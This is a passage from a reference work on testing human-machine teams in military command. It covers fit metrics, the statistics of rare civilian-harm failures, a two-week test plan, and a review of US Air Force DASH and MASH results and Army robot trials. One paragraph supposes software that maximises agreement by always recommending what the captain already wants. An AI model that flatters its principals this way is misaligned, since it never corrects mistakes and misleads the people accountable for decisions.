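| Representation | Accuracy at the right level of detail; the cost and exposure of collecting data; ability to take in new sources; detection of anomalies; display of uncertainty; help in understanding | How many anomalies the software finds and how many it invents | Whether the picture helps people understand |
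| Inference | Plausibility; consistency; match to current circumstances; value for deciding what to do | Whether an explanation contradicts a known fact | Whether it is good enough to act on |
| Output and adaptation | Quality of the decisions; response to feedback; ability to reconsider plans and goals | How soon a new report changes the assessment | Whether a decision was good |

For anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real cases that the software finds:

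$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct alarms}}{2 \times \text{correct alarms} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

The vehicle recogniser described earlier had 38 correct alarms, 48 false alarms and 2 misses in clear air, so it scored $76/126 = 0.60$. In dust it had 32 correct alarms, 144 false alarms and 8 misses, and scored 0.30. The score shows the decline clearly, but it treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, which few captains would accept.

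Plausibility depends more on opinion. Pfaff proposes that staff list competing explanations, including a null hypothesis, and rate how far each one explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence. Suppose one explanation is that the truck belongs to the enemy and another is that the neighbouring unit is driving a captured one. The truck's outline fits both. An officer who gives great weight to the report of captured trucks will prefer the second, while one who thinks those trucks are elsewhere will prefer the first. The method makes the officers state their reasons, but their scores measure their own judgement as well as the system's.

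Pfaff also adopts "cognitive resonance", a concept from Putnoki and Orosz. It measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations. Designing systems to maximise this score could do harm, because software that always recommended what the captain already wanted would score 1 but never correct a mistake. Pfaff presumably does not intend this, since he wants systems to encourage inquiry.

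Pfaff treats good decisions as evidence of good fit, but concedes that decision quality can be fully assessed only after the decision has been carried out. He uses eight criteria from earlier research, including correctness, timeliness and the decision-maker's confidence, though confidence is a less helpful measure.

Pfaff proposes repeating the scoring in every decision cycle and watching the trend. This could reveal gradual decline, but short-term success can also hide it. Pfaff retells the story of the prehistoric Natufian people, who hunted only male gazelles to preserve the herd. They chose the largest, so the gazelles became smaller over generations until the herd no longer provided enough meat. A count of successful hunts might not have shown this decline for years.

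Researchers could test the measures much as they have tested SAGAT. They would make two versions of a system and damage one, for example by removing the report of captured trucks. Officers would score both without knowing which was which. If the damaged version does not score lower, the measure is not detecting fit. If two officers give the same system very different scores, the measure is too inconsistent to support a purchasing decision. Pfaff reports no such trial. For now, some parts of fit can be scored and the rest are useful questions for a staff to discuss, a difference that an overall fit score would hide.

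### Why rare failures need so many trials

Suppose that the brigade wants evidence that the team fires on civilians in fewer than 1 per cent of missions. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of $n$ independent missions without a failure would be $(1-p)^n$. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $p$, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

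For 1 per cent, $n$ is 299, and for 0.1 per cent it is 2,995. A single failure raises the 299 to about 470.

Many good teams would fail this test. A team with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 missions without a failure. A tester who wants to accept good teams as well as reject bad ones needs many more trials.

A two-week exercise cannot provide them. Suppose 12 captains each complete two one-hour runs a day for ten working days, and the first two days are practice. That leaves $12 \times 8 \times 2 = 192$ runs. Half of these are done without the software for comparison, which leaves 96 with it. If none of the 96 ends in a failure, the brigade can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent.

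Even that is too generous, because the runs are not independent. A captain who overlooks a blocked camera once is likely to overlook it again, so a second run with the same captain provides less information than a run with a new one. A standard correction divides the number of runs by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per captain and $\rho$ measures how alike one captain's runs are. With eight runs each and $\rho = 0.2$, the 96 runs are worth

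$$\frac{96}{1 + 7 \times 0.2} = 40$$

independent ones. Forty runs without a failure support only a limit of about 7 per cent.

The exercise is much better at finding common faults. If one captain in five would misunderstand a display, the chance that all 12 understand it is $0.8^{12}$, or 7 per cent, so the testers will probably find the problem.

Testers can estimate the rate of rare failures by measuring separately how often the machines propose a harmful shot and how often people let one through. Suppose the machines, run overnight without people, propose a harmful shot in 40 of 10,000 simulated missions, or 0.4 per cent. In the exercise, the captains let through 24 of 96 planted harmful proposals, or 25 per cent. The estimated failure rate is then $0.004 \times 0.25 = 0.001$, or one mission in 1,000.

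This estimate depends on the simulation including the faults that occur in real missions. If it leaves out dust, even 10,000 simulated missions won't show the effect of dust blocking the cameras. Captains may also be less alert on an ordinary day than in an exercise full of planted errors. If they miss 50 per cent of errors, the failure rate doubles to one in 500.

### A test plan for the bridge

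The plan below fits the two-week exercise. It is this reference's own, and its pass marks are illustrative.

| Part of the test | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | Under jamming, captains with the software stop at least 90 per cent of harmful proposals in time and refuse no more than 10 per cent of sound ones. |
| People | Twelve captains who did not help to design the system, each with a sergeant. |
| Schedule | Two days of practice, with four runs each. Then eight days of testing, with two one-hour runs a day. |
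| Comparison | Each captain does eight runs with the software and eight without it, in random order. The machines also complete 10,000 simulated missions alone. |
| Task | Hold the bridge until the convoy crosses. Ten proposals to fire arrive in each run with the software, some of them together. |
| Stress | Link delays of up to 15 seconds, dust, convoy radio traffic and some runs at night. |
| Planted errors | 96 harmful proposals among 960, spread unevenly so that captains cannot predict them. They include captured trucks, blocked cameras and families missing from the summary. |
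| Changed intent | In half the runs with the software, the captain receives news that requires a new order. Testers score the machines wherever the old and new orders differ. |
| Awareness | Three SAGAT freezes in half the runs, never while a proposal is waiting. The other runs have none, in case the questions alert captains to the faults. |
| Other measures | Right and wrong advice accepted; options still open; the plain NASA-TLX average after each run; the time important facts take to reach the captain. |
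| Moral preconditions | Time to decide, independent evidence, competence, freedom to refuse and a complete record, each reported separately. Paired runs with and without families near the truck. |
| Pass marks | At least 87 of the 96 harmful proposals stopped, and no more than 86 of the 864 sound ones refused. Any shot at civilians halts the test for an investigation. |
| Reality check | Repeat six runs outdoors with unarmed vehicles and compare the results with the simulator's. |
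| After an update | Rerun all the simulated missions and every case that caused a mistake. Bring back at least four captains, and repeat the full exercise if the update changes labels, alerts or the rules for firing. |

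## What exercises and experiments have found

Armed forces have reported on exercises that measured much less than this plan would. Most of the published figures come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams write planning tools, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, test them on simulated problems. The tools recommend actions but do not fly, drive or fire anything. Similar software might help the captain place the drones at noon, but the results provide little evidence about commanding an armed vehicle at four o'clock.

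### More plans, and more bad ones

The first sprint, in April 2025, dealt with an early planning step, deciding which actions, from attack to rescue, are possible, permissible and desirable toward something on the battlefield. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how US and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then similar scenarios with software from four companies and a military coding team. With the software, the teams made decisions in an average of a seventh of the time they took with their existing tools. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

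If that means the same error rate, the number of bad solutions tripled too. For example, if people offer ten solutions and two are wrong, software that offers 30 at the same error rate gives six wrong ones, and somebody has to find them. The order of the runs also favoured the software, because the crews always worked without it first. They would probably have been faster the second time anyway, though almost certainly not seven times faster.

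In the second sprint, in July 2025, the tools had to choose the best available weapon system for each target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A person checking all of one tool's solutions within an hour would have less than 0.6 seconds for each.

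The software's accuracy again matched that of people. In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 1,800 of 6,000 recommendations would be invalid, and they might be hard to spot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a plan that used infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. A battle manager has to know both the weapon and the forecast to catch that error.

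Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, adds that the two tools ranked their recommendations based on the situation and the commander's intent. The ranking probably matters more than the number of solutions, since a commander may look at only five of the 300. The published figures show how many solutions were valid, but not how often the best ones ranked near the top.

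Estimates of the speed gain in this sprint range from 16-fold to 400-fold. Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), said that people made three plans in about 16 minutes and the software made ten in about eight seconds. By his figures, the software was 120 times faster at delivering a set of plans and 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the gain at 16-fold, according to Collins. His figure may include the time people spent working with the output, which would make it the most useful of the three.

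### Ninety-seven per cent against 48

The third sprint, in September 2025, produced the best-known result. US, Canadian and British operators and seven software teams worked on complete courses of action for problems such as planning a long-range strike or protecting a disabled navy ship. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. It also reports that the software could produce plans in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes.

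Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force judged the plans itself. Neither account gives the scoring rules or mentions any attempt to hide from the judges which plans came from software. Without that precaution, judges may score a plan higher because it looks thorough, or lower because a machine wrote it.

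The comparison also sets the best machine against typical people. Picking the best of several scores tends to exaggerate quality, because the top scorer is often lucky as well as good. If all seven tools were really right 85 per cent of the time, and the judges scored 30 plans from each, the top tool would score about 93 per cent on average by chance. A fairer comparison would use the average tool, or set the best tool against the best human crew.

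People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile data. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form its software could use. The people had to absorb the pages as they were, and often forgot or misremembered them under pressure. Part of the gap may reflect memory and preparation more than planning skill. Giving a third group a tidy, searchable copy of the briefing would show how much of the gap these factors explain.

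Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put the operators in unfamiliar conditions. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved space, the sea and cyberspace, and one junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for their normal networks. The operators would probably do better at familiar work, but war also produces unfamiliar problems, and the software was also new to joint staffs. Luck and tidy data are unlikely to explain all of a gap of 49 percentage points.

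The test was weaker at showing how the tools handled weather, the source of the infrared mistake in July. The simulation could not fully model weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that the tools had become able to match weapons to the weather.

The Air Force's claim that the software was "up to 90% faster" does not fit its own times. Going from 19 minutes to one minute saves

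$$1 - \frac{1}{19} \approx 0.947$$

or about 95 per cent, and anything under a minute saves more. A 90 per cent saving would leave 1.9 minutes. If "90% faster" instead meant working at 1.9 times the speed, a plan would take ten minutes. The percentage must come from some other comparison, perhaps one that included the operators' own work.

Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for turning a problem into an executable plan. Ohlund said in January 2026 that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

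### The machine's score or the team's

The figures of 97 per cent and under a minute describe the software's performance, not that of a human-machine team. This fits the experiments' purpose. Ohlund told Osborn (2026), in *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack*, that the 2025 sprints were meant to test whether AI was ready, whether companies had usable tools and how good the AI was.

The operators treated the output as a draft. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third sprint, described some of it as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If she needed five minutes to finish a draft that the software produced in one, the total would be six minutes, which is less than a third of 19 minutes but six times as long as the software alone.

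A reviewer's changes could make the plans better or worse. If she repairs two bad drafts but spoils five good ones, she leaves fewer viable plans than the software produced.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, or 2.3 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

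The average combines two patterns. People and AI together tended to beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, but tended to score lower than the AI alone when the AI was better. One explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to reject advice about it. Results also varied by task, with losses in making decisions and better results in creating content. Planning involves both, since somebody has to write the options and then choose one.

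The AI in those experiments is now several generations old, but the 2025 fact-checking study described earlier fits the same pattern. The Australian students did better with advice than without it, but that result compares the team only with people working alone. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more teams will probably score lower than their AI would alone. The third DASH sprint looks like such a case, since the best software scored twice as high as the people.

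That would be a reason to change how people review plans, but a weak reason to remove the reviewers, since they still supply facts the software lacks and are accountable for the result. For example, a battle manager could check each plan against recent events and the rules of engagement without redoing its fuel calculations.

The 2025 sprints could have tested this directly, because people and software worked together in them. The Air Force published the team's speed in the first sprint and the software's accuracy in all three. The most useful figure it did not publish is the share of plans that were valid after the operators had finished with them.

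### Joining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three earlier functions in a larger experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). One tool worked out what the force could do about a target, a second ranked the weapons or other capabilities that could do it, and a third built a full course of action. Henley (2026) reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that six companies and a military team wrote the tools. Members of the Air Force and Space Force operated them, and four allied nations observed.

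Tools from different companies worked together in each run through an "orchestrator" that the Air Force Research Laboratory had written. This program lets the tools exchange data and use the same definitions of terms, so a military can replace one tool without rebuilding the rest.

Mistakes also accumulate along a chain. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chain is right $0.97^3$, or about 91 per cent, of the time. Across all 13 steps, the figure falls to 67 per cent. A good test of the orchestrator would measure how much of each tool's uncertainty reaches the next tool.

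The evidence that MASH improved decisions is much weaker. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that with the software his team could do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the laboratory, described a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of plans in the second week. By then the crews had practised for a week and developers sitting behind them had been adjusting the tools, so a comparison between the two weeks cannot separate the effect of practice from that of the adjusted tools.

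Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends showed much faster decisions but that analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, 2026).

The Air Force ran another DASH experiment in July 2026, with a Space Force member leading the crew. Henley's official account, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026), shows researchers analysing the operators' workload. It quotes Frost as concluding that a well-designed team can free up a person's cognitive resources, but gives no scores. Even a large fall in workload would be ambiguous, because operators also have less to do when they stop checking the machine's output.

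In this sprint, the rules of engagement changed while crews were working, which makes it unusually relevant to command. Testers could use such runs to measure how faithfully changed intent is carried out.

The Army has its own planning tool, COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes its use in July at Project Convergence, the service's largest experiment. The laboratory behind COA-GPT has also tested soldiers with simulated vehicles, which is closer to the captain's job.

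### Thirteen soldiers and a mixed formation

Military Times describes a study dated 30 September 2026 in which the Army Research Laboratory had 13 soldiers run an air and ground formation in a two-week simulation. The formation had a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft from the Future Vertical Lift programme, and "launched effects", small drones that the other vehicles can release. People controlled the opposing force, so the enemy could adapt.

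The soldiers adapted quickly and coordinated well, and their self-rated workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. This is encouraging because earlier research gave good reason to expect extra machines to overload them. The researchers concluded that this kind of teaming was feasible under the conditions they tested.

Workload ratings may have stayed stable for several reasons. The machines may have done the extra work, as the Army hopes. Practice may also have offset the added workload. If, for example, harder missions added 20 points to a soldier's workload over the two weeks and experience took 20 points off, the ratings would stay flat, but a new soldier starting with the hardest mission would score 20 points higher. A soldier who stopped watching one of the robots could also report a stable workload.

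Thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest increase. If ratings ran from 0 to 100 and individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average change would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The soldiers also worked as one formation, so the study provides little evidence of how much formations differ. Staffing also matters because 13 soldiers could share a load that falls mostly on the captain at the bridge.

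A companion study by the laboratory examined autonomous reconnaissance and screening, in which a force watches for an approaching enemy and reports it. The study identified trust between soldiers and robots, communications and shared understanding as needing more research. It also listed cognitive load, despite the laboratory's finding of stable workload. Military Times notes that these issues matter most when the enemy disrupts the radio link.

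In an outdoor trial some years earlier, a platoon began with two control vehicles for four robots but found that it needed a third to operate effectively and to work across different radio networks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*. Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024) also reports that the unit needed three control vehicles where planners had expected two, but it gives the ratio as three control vehicles for every two robots.

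The newer simulation used one control vehicle for two robots, the ratio the platoon had started with and abandoned. Soldiers steered the platoon's older robots remotely, so better autonomy may have made the smaller crew sufficient. But the platoon's soldiers also had trouble talking to one another and to the company commander, which a robot that steers itself does not solve. The Army could test whether the smaller crew is sufficient by repeating the simulated missions outdoors with the same soldiers.

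In an earlier field study of armed robots, Brewer, Baker and colleagues assessed crews' performance and tried out measures of team trust during live-fire gunnery at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020 (*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, 2022). The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that an army can collect such data during live fire.

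More recent exercises have focused more on demonstrating equipment. At Fort Bragg, soldiers in Project Sandhills 2.0 used small drones in a trial of ways to breach obstacles, alongside autonomous trucks, mine detectors and a counter-drone turret that fired only with human authorisation. Their feedback can help designers, but measuring how much the machines helped would require a comparison with soldiers breaching the same obstacles without robots.

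Two retired Army leaders, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, argue that brigades should train with large numbers of autonomous systems now and find failures at their home bases. They describe a progression from operating single machines, to supervising several, to commanding whole autonomous formations. The laboratory's simulation was somewhere in the middle of this progression. The Army is preparing for the later stages with a new command for autonomous systems and plans to field several kinds by fiscal year 2028. It plans to assess one autonomous breaching unit in early 2027.

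Two simulations put one person in charge of many machines. In *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026), the participant protects a convoy by directing three simulated operators, each with three partly autonomous drones, and can call for air strikes. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) uses a similar convoy task to assess decision support that responds to where the commander is looking. These designs are suited to studying a captain on the bridge who may be looking at the wrong screen. But because the operators are simulated, they misunderstand orders only if they are programmed to.

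### Allied trials and uncrewed wingmen

Canadian and British operators took part in DASH, but the published results do not separate them from the Americans, which prevents a useful comparison between countries. If British crews rejected more strike plans than American ones, for example, the cause might be different training or a different reading of the rules, and a tool that suited one country's crews might mislead the other's.

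US and Moroccan forces used ground robots in a live counterattack exercise at Cap Draa, Morocco, in May 2026, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army uses ground robots and combat vehicles* (2026). An exercise like this can show whether robots keep up with troops over rough ground, but the organisers would have to repeat it without the robots to show that they improve the attack.

Unlike many demonstrations, Ukraine's test of guided drones, described earlier, had an announced pass mark, but it did not test the pilots. The strongest allied evidence on the people involved still comes from the Australian desk experiments, which made proper comparisons but did not reproduce battlefield pressure.

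Public evidence on pilots who command uncrewed wingmen is even thinner. In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, Stassis (2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, says simulations and exercises will be key to increasing operators' trust in collaborative combat aircraft. This is an informed opinion about training, not a trial result. More trust is useful only if the aircraft is reliable enough to justify it, so the simulations should include wingmen that fail.

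### What each study measured

The table covers the main studies in this section and some of the experiments described earlier. A dash means the accounts discussed here report no result.

| Study | Speed | Decision quality | Awareness | Workload | Reliance | Authority | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Team seven times faster | Software's errors on par with people's | – | – | – | – | – |
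| DASH 2, July 2025 | Software 16 to 400 times faster | Software on par with people | – | Data collected, no figures | – | – | – |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Software under 1 minute, people 19 | Best software 97%, people 48% | – | – | – | – | – |
| MASH, May 2026 | One captain's estimate, five or six times faster | Said to improve, no figures | – | – | – | – | – |
| DASH, July 2026 | Said to improve, no figures | – | – | Data collected, no figures | – | – | – |
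| Outdoor robot platoon | – | – | – | Two control vehicles too few | – | – | – |
| Army Research Laboratory simulation, 2026 | – | – | – | Stable, by soldiers' own ratings | – | – | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | – | Team worse than the better of the two alone | – | – | – | – | – |
| Robot mule display | – | – | Better, but only of the robot | No increase | – | – | – |
| IMPACT | No slower with more explanation | Rose from 68% to 86% | – | No increase | Both good and bad advice scored | – | – |
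| Six Australian experiments, pooled | Faster with fuller display | Better | – | Lower | Bad advice rejected no more often | – | – |
| West Point cadets | – | – | – | – | Followed wrong advice less than civilians | – | – |
| Faas and colleagues, 2026 | – | Best with one option | – | – | – | Options varied, control not measured | Felt responsibility only |
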